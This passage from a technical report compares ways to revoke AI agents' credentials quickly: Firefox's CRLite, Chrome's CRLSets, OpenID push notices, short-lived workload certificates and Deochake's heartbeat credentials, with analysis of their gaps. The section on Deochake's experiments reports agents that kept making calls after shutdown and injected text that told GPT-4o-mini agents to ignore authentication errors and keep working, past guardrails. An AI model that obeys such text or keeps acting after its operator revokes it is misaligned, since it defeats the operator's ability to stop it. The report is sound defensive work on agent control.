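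The saving is similar in real data. On 31 October 2024 there were 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. The minimum size was 8.8 MB without grouping and 6.3 MB with grouping by issuer, and the actual file was 7.0 MB. Grouping by hour of expiry as well would lower the minimum to 5.2 MB, but describing so many groups would take space and offset some of the gain.

Fast delivery matters most during a mass revocation, which can also make the file much larger because H(p) is highest when half of a group is revoked. Schanck considers an imaginary CA with 180 million certificates that normally adds 0.29 MB to the file. If it revoked all 14 million certificates from one bad week, its share would rise to 10.6 MB. If certificates were also grouped by expiry date, its share would be only 0.27 MB, because a group that is entirely revoked needs almost no data.

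### CRLite in Firefox and CRLSets in Chrome

Mozilla's first experiments with CRLite in 2020 used an older kind of filter. By mid-2024 this version required downloading about 26 MB every ten days, which Schanck gives as one reason Mozilla had not turned it on for everyone. Mozilla enabled CRLite with clubcards for all desktop users from Firefox 137. In August 2025 it reported an average download of 300 kB a day, made up of a 4 MB file every 45 days and an update every 12 hours. CRLite came to Firefox for Android on 11 November 2025, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025).

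Chrome relies on CRLSets, small selections of revocations that Google sends to the browser daily. Mozilla put their size at 600 kB in August 2025 and their coverage at about 35,000 of the 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%. Google does not publish exactly how it selects them. Since 2024, it has aimed to add certificates within 24 to 48 hours if they were revoked because of a stolen key. Firefox also has a short list called OneCRL for revoked intermediate certificates, which CAs use to sign website certificates.

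Mozilla argues that a browser needs all the revocations, because about half have no stated reason and CAs often use the reason codes ambiguously. A partial list like Chrome's can therefore miss dangerous cases. In *Mozilla News*, a briefing to CAs, Wilson (2026) proposed dividing revocations into security-related and administrative ones, partly to keep CRLite more up to date and make it easier to scale. If CAs labelled revocations reliably, leaving out the administrative ones would be less risky.

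In tests with Firefox's preview version, Schanck found that CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. It could not handle the 5% that involved certificates outside the filter, probably new ones and those from private CAs, or the 2% that came from users who had not yet downloaded a filter.

Mozilla's two accounts put the number of revoked certificates at 8.7 million in October 2024 and 4 million in August 2025. Neither explains the gap, but it probably arose because revoked certificates leave the count when they expire. Data published with Schanck's paper show the file shrinking from 7.1 to 6.4 MB between 29 October and 11 November 2024. If there were still about 900 million live certificates, the size formula implies that the number of revoked ones fell by about a million in those two weeks. The drop also affects the comparison with Chrome, whose CRLSets contained 28,669 certificates in October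 2024, only 0.3% of the larger total.

### Which agent credentials could use such lists

CRLite requires a complete record of the credentials in use, someone to build and distribute the filter, and tolerance for a delay of hours. An agent that offers a service under its own domain name usually meets the first condition, because its web certificate is already in the public logs. The software that connects to the agent would still have to adopt CRLite. Mozilla has released the code and says in *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* that it designed the system for other internet clients as well as browsers.

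But when an agent calls a service, the service must check the agent's own credential. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second certificate for this, which a private CA issues for one version of an agent. A registration authority logs each registration and revocation, and GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes a working registry of this kind. Where the log is public, someone could build a CRLite-style filter from it. But several registration authorities may each run their own log, and companies can keep internal logs private. A filter updated every 12 hours would also be far slower than the proposal's target of having revocations appear in the private CA's OCSP answers or CRLs within five minutes.

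An organisation that issues its own credentials does not need a public log, because it has its own records. *Atlas* (2026), a design for connected devices, takes this approach, publishing a compressed filter for each device maker that gateways check locally. For new agent credentials, though, the issuer can give each one an index and use a status list. Schanck compared the two methods on a simulated list of a million entries with 1% revoked. The clubcard took 11.1 kB and the compressed bit array 12.8 kB, a difference too small to justify the clubcard's extra complexity.

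*Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) proposes another compact format for internal networks. Certificates have consecutive numbers, and each verifier holds a list of revoked ranges. If Deochake's 50 sub-agents had consecutive numbers, one range would cover them all. Consecutive numbers can weaken privacy by revealing which credentials belong together, so Looker and colleagues recommend random indexes.

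CRLite cannot work for the sub-agents' one-hour OAuth tokens. The tokens would expire before the 24-hour margin passed, and a public log of bearer tokens would let anyone use them. A status list can cover them, but only if verifiers refresh it much more often than once an hour. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a proposal for an index of agents, advises keeping cache times shorter than the shortest credential lifetime. That is not enough by itself, since a 50-minute cache could still let a revoked one-hour token work for most of its lifetime. When a gateway checks credentials on behalf of other services, those services also need to know how old its status information is. *OpenAgenet* (2026) recommends attaching the source and time of the status to each result.

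If an agent derives a new token from its own without contacting the issuer, neither method can list the new token, because the issuer has no record of it and has given it no index. The issuer can only revoke the parent token and depend on verifiers to check the parent's status as well.

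## Sending revocation notices to verifiers

A verifier that relies on a status list learns of a revocation only when it next downloads the list. Push-based revocation avoids that wait because the issuer sends a notice as soon as it revokes a credential. OAuth had no standard for such notices in 2013, but the Shared Signals Framework now provides one. The framework became final in September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines event types for it.

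Both protocols come from the OpenID Foundation, which also publishes the widely used login standard OpenID Connect. In its announcement, the foundation explained that services that let users log in through another company's system had no way to receive security updates after the login, although sessions often last days or weeks (OpenID Foundation, 2025). It named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had already adopted the protocols.

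### One "session revoked" notice from start to finish

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the sender of notices the transmitter and the service that gets them the receiver. The transmitter is typically the issuer or a login provider, and the receiver is a verifier. If the authorization server in Deochake's example sends notices to the company's code repository service, the server is the transmitter and the repository service is the receiver.

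1. The repository service registers a stream, which is a standing arrangement to receive notices. Its request lists the event types it wants and the address for delivery. The server replies with the types it will actually deliver, which may be fewer.
2. The operator stops the orchestrator and revokes its session. The server writes a security event token, a signed message that identifies the issuer, the intended receiver, the event and its subject.
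3. The server sends the message to the repository service's address in an ordinary web request (HTTP POST).
4. The repository service checks that the message is genuine and meant for it, and that it accepts notices from this issuer and this sender. It stores the message and replies "202 Accepted".
5. The repository service ends the session.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the content of the message. A "session revoked" event can identify one session or a combination such as a user, a device and a customer account, in which case it applies to every matching session. The message may also include a reason, the time of the revocation, and whether an administrator, a user, a policy or a system triggered it. A receiver can compare the time of the revocation with the time the issuer wrote the notice to measure the delay, which is 168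 seconds in one invented sample message. A "credential change" event can report that an issuer has revoked an X.509 certificate with a given serial number.

Steps 3 to 5 follow *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues. The paper recommends that the receiver reply before acting on the notice, so that the sender isn't kept waiting. The reply therefore confirms only that the receiver has stored a valid notice.

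### Polling a queue of notices

Push delivery requires an address that the sender can reach, which a receiver behind a company firewall may not have. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, 2020) describes polling, in which the sender queues notices and the receiver requests them. The receiver acknowledges each notice by its identifier in a later request, and the sender may resend unacknowledged notices. If a receiver registers a stream without choosing a delivery method, the framework defaults to polling.

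By default, the sender holds a polling request open until a notice is ready or a time limit passes. This is called long polling, and it can deliver a notice almost as quickly as push. If the receiver instead polls once a minute and asks for an immediate reply each time, a notice can wait up to a minute.

Polling a queue combines pull and push. The receiver opens the connection, as it does for a status list or an introspection query, but the sender supplies a record of changes rather than the current status of a particular credential. Unlike introspection, polling does not show the issuer which token a service is checking or when an agent makes a call.

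### Requests and commands to end access

Backman and colleagues state that security event tokens (SETs) "are not commands", so a receiver may ignore a notice. Under the framework, a notice can be either information only or something the receiver must enforce, depending on the deployment. Two other proposals let one party tell another to end access.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes an address at the authorization server where an outside party, such as a security monitoring tool or the company's login provider, can request the revocation of all of a user's tokens. The server must revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before it issues any more tokens. It should also invalidate access tokens, but this is optional because a server may have no practical way to invalidate self-contained ones.

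The server replies with a success code once it has accepted the request and begun the work, but the work may not be complete, and the access tokens may even keep working until they expire. An operator who restores clean code as soon as the reply arrives could find that the sub-agents are still committing bad patches. Parecki therefore describes an optional second message, in which the authorization server sends a CAEP "session revoked" event back to the requester after revoking all the tokens and enforcing the new login. If some self-contained tokens remain valid, a careful server would have to wait for them to expire before sending this event.

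*OpenID Provider Commands 1.0* (Hardt and McGuinness, 2025) lets a login provider send signed, account-level commands to services that accept its logins. A service that receives an "invalidate" command must revoke all of the account's sessions and tokens, including long-term access that the user has granted to other applications. The service can do this immediately and reply with the result, or it can accept an asynchronous version of the command and report back later.

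The "invalidate" command revokes an account's sessions and tokens but leaves the account active, so an agent that can still log in could start a new session. The "suspend" command also makes the account unavailable until the provider reactivates it, so it is the better choice for an agent that its operator no longer trusts. Support for each command is optional, so the provider must first ask which ones a service accepts.

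Neither proposal is a finished standard. Parecki's was an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in August 2026. The September 2025 text of *OpenID Provider Commands* is still a draft, and its privacy section is unwritten.

### Notices about agents

CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so an agent can already be the subject of a notice. The working group discussed agents in September 2025. *Call notes* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) records participants asking how to revoke an agent's session, what should trigger the revocation and what harm it might cause. One participant, George Fletcher, thought agents should be able to use CAEP and that the group might need to define new events for them. Tulshibagwale suggested the existing "token claims change" event could also be useful. An issuer could use it to report that an agent's permissions have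 narrowed, without ending the session.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out the minimum that products must support to work together. The July 2026 draft covers session revocation, credential changes and changes in whether a device meets security rules, but it has no event specific to agents. A product needs to support only one of these three, so a service that supports only session events may be unable to process a notice that a certificate has been revoked.

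The draft also limits how precisely a notice can identify an agent. The framework has a format for identifying one signed token by its issuer and serial identifier, but the profile doesn't require products to support that format. For events about users or agents, the profile requires support only for email addresses and account identifiers assigned by an issuer. To revoke one sub-agent's access through products that support only this minimum, the company would have to give each of the 50 sub-agents its own account identifier. South notes that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from its user's. A notice that identifies an agent only by its user's account could therefore log out the person and stop the user's other agents.

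The profile's 60-day public review began on 27 July 2026, but the working group did not proceed to a vote because of the feedback. On 15 September it agreed to revise the text and then restart both its own 15-day review and the 60-day public review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The framework and CAEP remain final. The group has also worked on testing. Its agenda for a February meeting included tests for CAEP receivers and the launch of certification (Tulshibagwale, *Call notes*, 2026).

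### What has to work for a notice to take effect

The sender must know about every verifier. Because services can check self-contained tokens on their own, the issuer may not know that a particular service exists. The framework relies on services to register themselves. If the repositories and build pipelines in Deochake's example have registered but the deployment targets have not, the sub-agents can keep deploying code until their tokens expire. A service that runs on several machines must also pass each notice on to all of them.

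If the connection fails, the sender must try again later. Backman and colleagues leave the retry policy to each deployment. If the network fails just before the reply arrives, the sender can't tell whether the receiver has the notice. It can resend the notice, assume delivery succeeded, or set the notice aside for a person to examine. For revocation, resending is the safest option, because a duplicate does little harm, while a missing notice leaves the agent with access. Once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, it can't count on getting another copy. If it keeps its list of revoked tokens only in memory, it will lose the list when it restarts.

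Late and repeated notices can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose an operator revokes all of an agent's sessions at 10:00, repairs the agent and lets it log in again at 10:10. If a delayed notice arrives at 10:15, a service that ignores the time of the revocation will end the new session too. If a sender has held back several notices about one subject during a pause, the framework requires it to send them in order, or to send only the latest ones that still matter. The push standard has no sequence numbers, so a receiver should compare the revocation time with the start of each session. The field for this time is optional in CAEP, but it would be wise for an operator to require it.

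Finally, the receiver must enforce the notice. An acknowledgement does not prove that it has, and a later section describes experiments in which receivers acknowledged notices without enforcing them.

### Why silence is ambiguous

A service that has received no notices all day can't tell whether the issuer has revoked nothing, the connection has broken, or the stream is misconfigured. Tulshibagwale and colleagues point out that this problem is worst where events are rare, as most operators hope revocations will be. Push fails open unless the operator adds another safeguard, because a service keeps accepting a token until it receives a revocation notice. An attacker who can block the notices can therefore keep using a revoked token, much as an attacker on hotel Wi-Fi could block an OCSP query.

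Streams can also stop without an attack. A sender may pause a stream, in which case it should hold new notices but may drop some. If it disables the stream, it holds none. A sender can also set a time limit after which it may pause, disable or delete an inactive stream. For push streams, only calls to the sender's stream management interface count as activity, so a service that acknowledges every notice but never calls that interface can lose its stream. The framework requires the sender to announce that it is pausing or disabling a stream, but not that it is deleting one.

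The receiver can test a stream by requesting a verification event. It sends the transmitter an arbitrary string, and the transmitter returns the string in a signed notice on the same stream. If the notice arrives and passes the receiver's checks, delivery and signing both work. The framework recommends that transmitters offer this test, and the draft interoperability profile requires it.

A successful test does not show that the receiver has every earlier notice. The transmitter may send the verification event ahead of revocations still in its queue, and it cannot restore notices it has already dropped. The stream may also fail after the test, so the receiver must repeat it. If a test fails, the service could introspect each token until the stream works again, or fail closed if it cannot reach the issuer.

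Polling makes some failures easier to notice. If the sender is unreachable, the receiver's request fails. An empty reply means the sender is running and has no notices waiting. However, Backman allows senders to discard notices that have waited too long or take up too much storage, so a receiver that has been offline for a week may have missed notices even if the queue is empty.

A receiver that has missed notices needs the current status of every credential it might accept. The framework's management interface has no request for past notices, but the receiver can periodically download a status list. If it downloads the list every ten minutes and the issuer keeps it up to date, a lost notice adds about ten minutes to the exposure window. The list also helps a service that registers after the issuer has sent a notice. *OpenID Provider Commands* offers a similar check in the other direction,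 which lets the login provider request the state of every account at a service and correct any that differ from its own records.

### How many messages push requires

If an issuer makes R revocations and notifies V verifiers of each one, it must send R × V notices, not counting retries. If each verifier instead makes q introspection queries over the same period, they make q × V queries in total. Sending notices therefore takes fewer messages whenever R is smaller than q, regardless of the number of verifiers. Agents make many calls for each revocation, so the difference can be large.

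The table extends the earlier figures for Deochake's example to one hour and adds figures for push. Each of the 50 sub-agents still makes two calls a second, spread across three services. The company revokes all 50 tokens once. The introspection and status-list figures cover an hour of normal operation.

| Method | Requests or notices in one hour |
|---|---|
| Introspection on every call | 360,000 |
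| Introspection with replies cached for 30 seconds | about 18,000 |
| Status list downloaded every 30 seconds | 360 |
| Push, with one notice for each token | 150 |
| Push, with one notice covering all 50 sub-agents | 3 |

The last row applies only if all 50 sub-agents share an identifier that the three services recognize. The push figures also exclude tests of the stream. If each service requested a verification event every 30 seconds, the three would receive 360 test notices an hour, which equals the number of status-list downloads. Unlike a verification event, a download also reveals revocations that the service has missed. Push therefore saves few messages for a company that wants to confirm every half minute that its services are up to date, though it can still deliver a revocation sooner.

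An issuer with many customers may have to push a very large number of notices. If it revoked 100,000 tokens a day and notified 10,000 services of each one, it would send a billion notices a day, mostly to services that had never seen the token. The framework lets a receiver ask for notices about particular subjects only, which reduces the number. But the issuer then learns which agents each service deals with, although it does not see every call as it would with uncached introspection. The sender may also ignore a request to add a subject and still reply that it succeeded. The draft interoperability profile tells receivers to assume that a stream covers all subjects, which avoids these requests but means the issuer has to send all R × V notices again.

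### Combining push with short lifetimes

A pushed revocation notice ends access sooner if it arrives, and a short token lifetime limits the exposure if it doesn't. Suppose the operator revokes the 50 one-hour tokens when they have 40 minutes left. The repositories and build pipelines receive their notices within two seconds, but the sender can't reach the deployment targets, which could keep accepting the tokens until they expire.

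| Method | Repositories and build pipelines | Deployment targets |
|---|---|---|
| Push with tokens that do not expire | 2 seconds | No limit |
| One-hour lifetime without push | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Push with a one-hour lifetime | 2 seconds | 40 minutes |

Combining push notices with token expiry works better than either method alone when most notices arrive well before the tokens would expire, but some may not arrive at all. It gains little if tokens last only 30 seconds, because a notice can then cut the time a revoked token keeps working by at most 30 seconds. It also doesn't help at a service that has not registered for notices. The token lifetime must still be short enough for the operator to tolerate the damage from a missed notice. That damage depends on how fast the agent acts, as a later section calculates.

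The issuer must also stop renewing the tokens. Otherwise a sub-agent could use its refresh token to get a new access token that the notice does not cover. Parecki's proposal requires the server to prevent this by revoking refresh tokens, even when it leaves access tokens to expire.

Short lifetimes also make notices easier to manage. A service must keep a revoked token on its list until the token would have expired. It can delete the entry for a one-hour token after an hour, but an API key with no expiry date would have to stay on the list indefinitely.

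## Credentials that lapse unless renewed

An issuer of short-lived credentials doesn't need revocation notices or lists, because it can decline to renew a credential and let it expire. But every agent must keep renewing its credential, including the great majority whose credentials nobody wants to revoke.

### Rivest's argument for newer certificates

In his 1998 paper *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that the verifier should decide how recent the evidence must be, because the verifier bears the risk of accepting a stale certificate. A badge-checker at the door to a sensitive room may need evidence less than a day old that someone still works for the company, but a weekly revocation list cannot provide it.

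Rivest also thought that the holder should collect the evidence and present it, which spares a busy verifier from querying issuers or tracking unfinished requests. The simplest evidence is a newly issued certificate. If the verifier requires one issued in the past day, an employee fired last week can't produce it.

Under this proposal, each certificate would contain two end dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the first date, and nobody should accept it after the second. Between the two, a verifier may accept it for low-risk purposes or ask for a newer one. An issuer of agents' credentials could safely guarantee them only for a very short time, because it cannot revoke them during that time.

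Today's tokens only partly fit this advice, because the issuer chooses the lifetime. But a verifier can be stricter if the token includes its time of issue. In Deochake's example, the deployment targets could refuse any token more than five minutes old, while the repositories accept the same token for its full hour. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may authorize a transaction, similarly gives each piece of evidence a maximum age that depends partly on the transaction's risk. The verifier checks this limit when it relies on the evidence, such as when someone initiates a payment.

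Short lifetimes alone do not solve the problem of stolen keys, since a thief who has an agent's key may be able to request the next credential as easily as the agent can. Rivest treated stolen keys as a separate problem. He proposed that the owner of a stolen key publish a "suicide note", a statement signed with that key declaring it dead. A network of "suicide bureaus" would collect these notes and issue certificates of health for keys without one.

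### Shorter certificates on the web

Browser makers and CAs have come to rely more on expiry. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts when it was issued and becomes less reliable as they change. It also calls status services unreliable, partly because several parties must act before a revocation has any effect, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

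*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) describes a ballot that reduces the maximum lifetime of a public web certificate in three steps. The limit fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Of the 30 certificate authorities (CAs) that voted, 25 supported the change and five abstained. All four browser makers voted for it. TWCA, a CA that abstained, called the last step too drastic. In a statement that Helme reproduces on a web security blog, TWCA warned that sites unable to automate renewal might abandon encrypted connections.

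Let's Encrypt offers optional certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). It does not plan to make them the default, because many site owners have not fully automated renewal. The default lifetime will fall from 90 to 45 days over the next few years.

The industry's current rules, the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates*, define a short-lived certificate as one valid for at most seven days. Ristić explains in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that such certificates contain no revocation information. Let's Encrypt's 160-hour lifetime is eight hours below the limit. A reply in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"* attributes this caution to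 an earlier mistake, when Let's Encrypt issued 90-day certificates that lasted one second too long.

Even a certificate that expires after 160 hours lasts far too long to replace revocation for most agents. An agent that made two calls a second would make more than a million calls in that time.

### Workload identities and the cost of renewal

Identity systems for software inside a company use much shorter lifetimes. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. By default, SPIRE issues certificates that last one hour and signed tokens that last five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. A helper program on each machine renews each certificate halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

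If N agents hold credentials that last L seconds and renew them halfway through that lifetime, the issuer must handle 2N/L renewals a second. If the issuer goes down, each agent's credential remains valid for between L/2 and L seconds, depending on how recently the agent renewed it. The table gives the results for 10,000 agents whose renewals are evenly spread.

| Lifetime | Renewals per second | First agents lose access after an outage of | Longest exposure window, and outage that stops every agent |
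|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 0.03 | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| 1 hour | 5.6 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 67 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 40 seconds | 500 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |

When a credential lapses, the verifier can't tell whether the issuer refused to renew it or was unable to. A shorter lifetime therefore stops bad agents sooner, but it also leaves less time to repair a failed issuer before good agents stop working.

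Agents can survive longer outages by renewing earlier. If they renewed five-minute credentials every minute, the first agents would lose access four minutes into an outage instead of two and a half, but the issuer would have to handle 167 renewals a second. However early they renew, the outage they can survive is shorter than the longest exposure window. SPIRE has a setting for the length of outage that certificates should survive, but the minimum is 24 hours and the certificate must last at least 12 hours longer than that, so the setting is no use with one-hour certificates.

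The computing load is small. Deochake measured about 0.05 milliseconds for one signature on a desktop computer, so signing 67 credentials a second would take less than 1% of a processor core. The issuer must also identify each agent and look up its permissions, which takes longer. The load depends on the number of agents, not the number of calls they make. With five-minute tokens, the 50 sub-agents in the running example would make 1,200 renewals an hour, compared with about 18,000 introspection queries when services cache replies for 30 seconds.

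Renewals can also bunch together when many agents start at once or an operator replaces a signing key. For forced renewals of certificates, software from the identity vendor SPIRL adds a random delay of up to 60 seconds and limits each machine to 20 renewals a second. A 60-second delay would outlast a 40-second credential. Operators can't assume that every workload token is short-lived. SPIRL's signed tokens last 24 hours by default, and its software cannot renew them early because it keeps no record of them.

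SPIRE's helper program waits longer after each failed attempt to contact the server, up to four minutes by default. Some agents could therefore remain without valid credentials for several minutes after the server returns from a long outage. Operators can shorten the maximum wait, but this sends more requests to a server that may still be recovering.

A second issuer can keep renewals going when the first fails. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes two SPIRE servers that share neither a database nor a signing key. Each machine connects to both and uses whichever responds. To stop an agent's renewals, the operator must remove its entry from both servers, since either one could keep issuing certificates to it.

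Renewal works as revocation only if the issuer checks each time whether the agent should still have access. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions, which gives the issuer something to check. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* notes that when agents delegate to one another, forced refresh makes it possible to revoke any branch of the delegation tree but adds a delay that depends on the tree's depth. Limits on the number of uses, covered in the next section, can restrict what a fast agent does before its credential expires.

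### How heartbeat credentials work

Deochake's Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials reduce the exposure window to seconds without requiring a central issuer to renew every credential. A parent agent signs a heartbeat at regular intervals, and its children must include a recent one whenever they use a service. This resembles a lease in a distributed system, where a client keeps a right only while it keeps renewing it. Unlike a lease, which is a record on a server, a heartbeat is a signed message that any verifier can check on its own.

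Each agent has an identity key pair, whose private key is sk. From sk, it derives two more secrets:

- a heartbeat key pair, consisting of a private key hsk that signs only heartbeats and a public key hpk that verifiers use to check them
- a child derivation key, cdk, from which it creates its children's identity keys

The parent computes a child's private key from cdk and the child's identifier, id, using a method developed for Bitcoin wallets. The child can't reverse the calculation to find its parent's keys. The parent also writes H(hpk ‖ id) into the child's credential, where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. This hash ties the child to that parent's heartbeats.

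The protocol then works as follows.

1. Every Δ seconds, the parent divides the current time t by Δ and rounds down to get an epoch number, e = ⌊t/Δ⌋. It signs H(hpk ‖ e) with hsk and sends the resulting heartbeat, about 168 bytes long, to its children.
2. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random challenge.
3. The child signs the challenge, the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature with its own private key. It sends this proof to the service along with its credential.
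4. The service checks that the current epoch is no more than W/Δ epochs after the heartbeat's, where W is the maximum age in seconds. It then checks the parent's signature, the binding in the credential and the child's signature.

The service needs only its own clock and the parent's public heartbeat key, which it must have stored in advance. This is close to Rivest's design, because the child supplies the evidence and the service decides how old it may be. A deployment target could set a shorter maximum age, W, than a code repository.

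If the 50 sub-agents in the running example had used heartbeat credentials, stopping the orchestrator would have ended their access too, even if no service had received a revocation notice.

### Why the window is at most 40 seconds

Suppose the operator stops the parent at time t₀. The last heartbeat has epoch e₀ = ⌊t₀/Δ⌋. If W is a multiple of Δ, a verifier whose clock shows time v accepts this heartbeat only while

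⌊v/Δ⌋ − e₀ ≤ W/Δ.

This means that v must be less than (e₀ + W/Δ + 1)Δ, which equals e₀Δ + W + Δ. Since e₀Δ is no later than t₀, the verifier stops accepting the heartbeat by the time its own clock reaches t₀ + W + Δ. If that clock is up to ε seconds slow compared with the parent's, the exposure window is at most

W + Δ + ε.

With W = 30 seconds and Δ = 10 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error. The extra ten seconds come from the verifier counting whole epochs. The parent's last heartbeat remains usable for almost 40 seconds if the parent stops just after an epoch begins, but only about 30 seconds if it stops just before the epoch ends.

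The limit runs from the shutdown and doesn't include the time the operator needs to notice that something is wrong. Deochake leaves detection to separate monitoring.

### What the experiments found

Deochake first tested the protocol without a language model. With two-second heartbeats, the measured window was 7.8 seconds, under the limit of 8 seconds. With ten-second heartbeats, it was 39.2 seconds, under the limit of 40. In another test, a child received one heartbeat and then lost contact with its parent. The verifier accepted the heartbeat for the next three epochs and refused it in the fourth, as the protocol requires.

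Further tests used agents built on the language model GPT-4o-mini that reviewed code, read and wrote files, queried databases and ran commands. After shutdown, agents with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls during an 11.9-second window and none afterwards. At that rate, about four calls a second, 175 calls would take only 43 seconds, so the OAuth count probably covers only a small part of the hour. A full hour at the same rate would produce more than 14,000 calls. Heartbeat checks added 0.71% to total tool-call time.

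Deochake also inserted text that told the agents to ignore authentication errors and keep working. Guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, failed to stop 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, the model tried ten more calls and the system refused them all. The paper's headline result of zero calls after revocation applies only once the window has closed. Calls can still succeed before then, as the earlier 48 did.

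A heartbeat scheme could also stop legitimate agents when messages go missing. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 epochs, with ten-second heartbeats and a maximum age of 30 seconds. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats, verifiers refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. At 30% loss, they refused 1.24%. Reducing the maximum age to ten seconds raised the refusal rate at 10% loss to 1.11%, because a child could then miss fewer heartbeats in a row.

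Deochake says the rate is low because a child must miss four heartbeats in a row. But at 10% loss, the probability of four misses in a row is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, one-fifteenth of the measured rate. The difference probably comes from the start of the simulation, when a child that misses its first heartbeat has no earlier one to use. If each child makes one attempt per epoch, this effect raises the expected rate to about 0.12% at 10% loss and 1.2% at 30%, close to what the simulation found. Giving each child a heartbeat when it is created would avoid most of the false refusals at 10% loss.

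The parent can also send heartbeats for future epochs. In the simulation, a reserve of three reduced the false refusals at 10% loss to 0.01%. But a child could keep using that reserve after the shutdown, which would raise the 40-second limit to 70 seconds. The simulation treated each loss as independent, while a real network failure can block every heartbeat for minutes. All the children would then lose access within 40 seconds of the last delivery.

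### Do grandchildren lose access?

Deochake claims that stopping one agent cuts off all its descendants, but the printed verification algorithm checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat. Suppose a root agent creates a coordinator, which creates a worker. The operator stops the root, but the coordinator keeps running and signing heartbeats. Services will soon refuse the coordinator because it has no fresh heartbeat from the root, but the worker can still present the coordinator's heartbeats and pass all four checks. Key derivation does not prevent this, because it happens only once, when the parent creates the child.

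According to the paper's limitations section, the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the hierarchy. This suggests that the verifier should check a heartbeat from every ancestor, but neither the printed proof format nor the verification algorithm includes those extra heartbeats.

The experiments don't show whether the software checks the whole chain. Deochake stopped the root of a hierarchy of 49 agents, with three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers below it, and all the others lost access within 16 seconds, under the limit of 20. In a separate test with three levels, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit of 8. If each level had kept signing until its own parent's heartbeat became stale, the delays could have added up, and the lower levels might have taken much longer. So the software may check the whole chain, or stopping the root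 may have made the agents below it stop signing too. Only a test in which the coordinators deliberately kept signing after the root stopped could distinguish these explanations.

One remedy is for each agent to stop signing when its parent's heartbeat becomes stale. The limit would then be 40 seconds per level, or two minutes for the sub-workers, and a compromised coordinator could ignore the rule. It would be safer for a child to present a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor. The limit would then stay at 40 seconds at any depth, but each service would have to store every ancestor's public heartbeat key and check more signatures.

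Without such a check, an attacker who controls a coordinator could create a new child, sign heartbeats for it, and use it at any service that already trusts the coordinator's heartbeat key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits Deochake's scheme with cascading revocation, subject to its assumptions about timing and keys. Before relying on that property, an implementer should confirm that the software checks every level.

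The method for revoking a single child also has a gap. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that child but keeps sending them to its siblings. Every sibling receives the same heartbeat and includes the heartbeat's signature in each proof, so the excluded child can stay valid by getting a copy from a sibling or from the network. A separate heartbeat naming each child would prevent this, but the parent would have to sign one for every child.

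The printed age check also has no rule against heartbeats dated in the future, although Deochake reports that the tested software rejects them. A parent can tell its children to shut down by sending a special heartbeat with the largest possible epoch number. If an implementer followed the printed check without adding the missing rule, a child that ignored the shutdown order could use that message as a heartbeat that never becomes stale.

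### Heartbeat delivery, parent keys and clocks

A verifier can check a short-lived certificate offline, although Deochake's comparison of revocation methods lists heartbeats as the only one that works offline. The certificate's holder needs a connection to renew it, just as a child needs one to receive heartbeats. Heartbeats therefore have the greatest advantage when children can reach their parent more reliably than a central issuer, for example because they run on the same machine.

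The offline protection fails if a thief copies a parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can keep signing heartbeats until the root authority has notified every verifier. Deochake therefore recommends keeping the key in a secure enclave, hardware that uses a key without revealing it to other software. Since the heartbeat key is derived from the parent's identity key, the enclave must protect the identity key too.

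The enclave must also control which epochs it signs. Otherwise, an attacker who briefly took over the parent's software could request a year of heartbeats in advance. With ten-second epochs, that is about 3.2 million signatures. At the 0.05 milliseconds each that Deochake measured on an ordinary processor, signing them would take less than three minutes, though an enclave might be much slower. The children could then continue for a year after the parent stopped. An enclave with its own trusted clock could prevent this by refusing to sign for future epochs.

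Verifiers also need reliable clocks. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older than they are, so agents lose access too early, while a slow clock lengthens the exposure window. When Deochake set the verifier's clock 30 seconds behind, the measured window grew from 40 to 70 seconds. Without correction, an ordinary computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so a verifier cut off from the network would take about 17 days to drift 30 seconds. Deliberate tampering is a greater danger, because anyone who can set the verifier's clock back can make old heartbeats look fresh.

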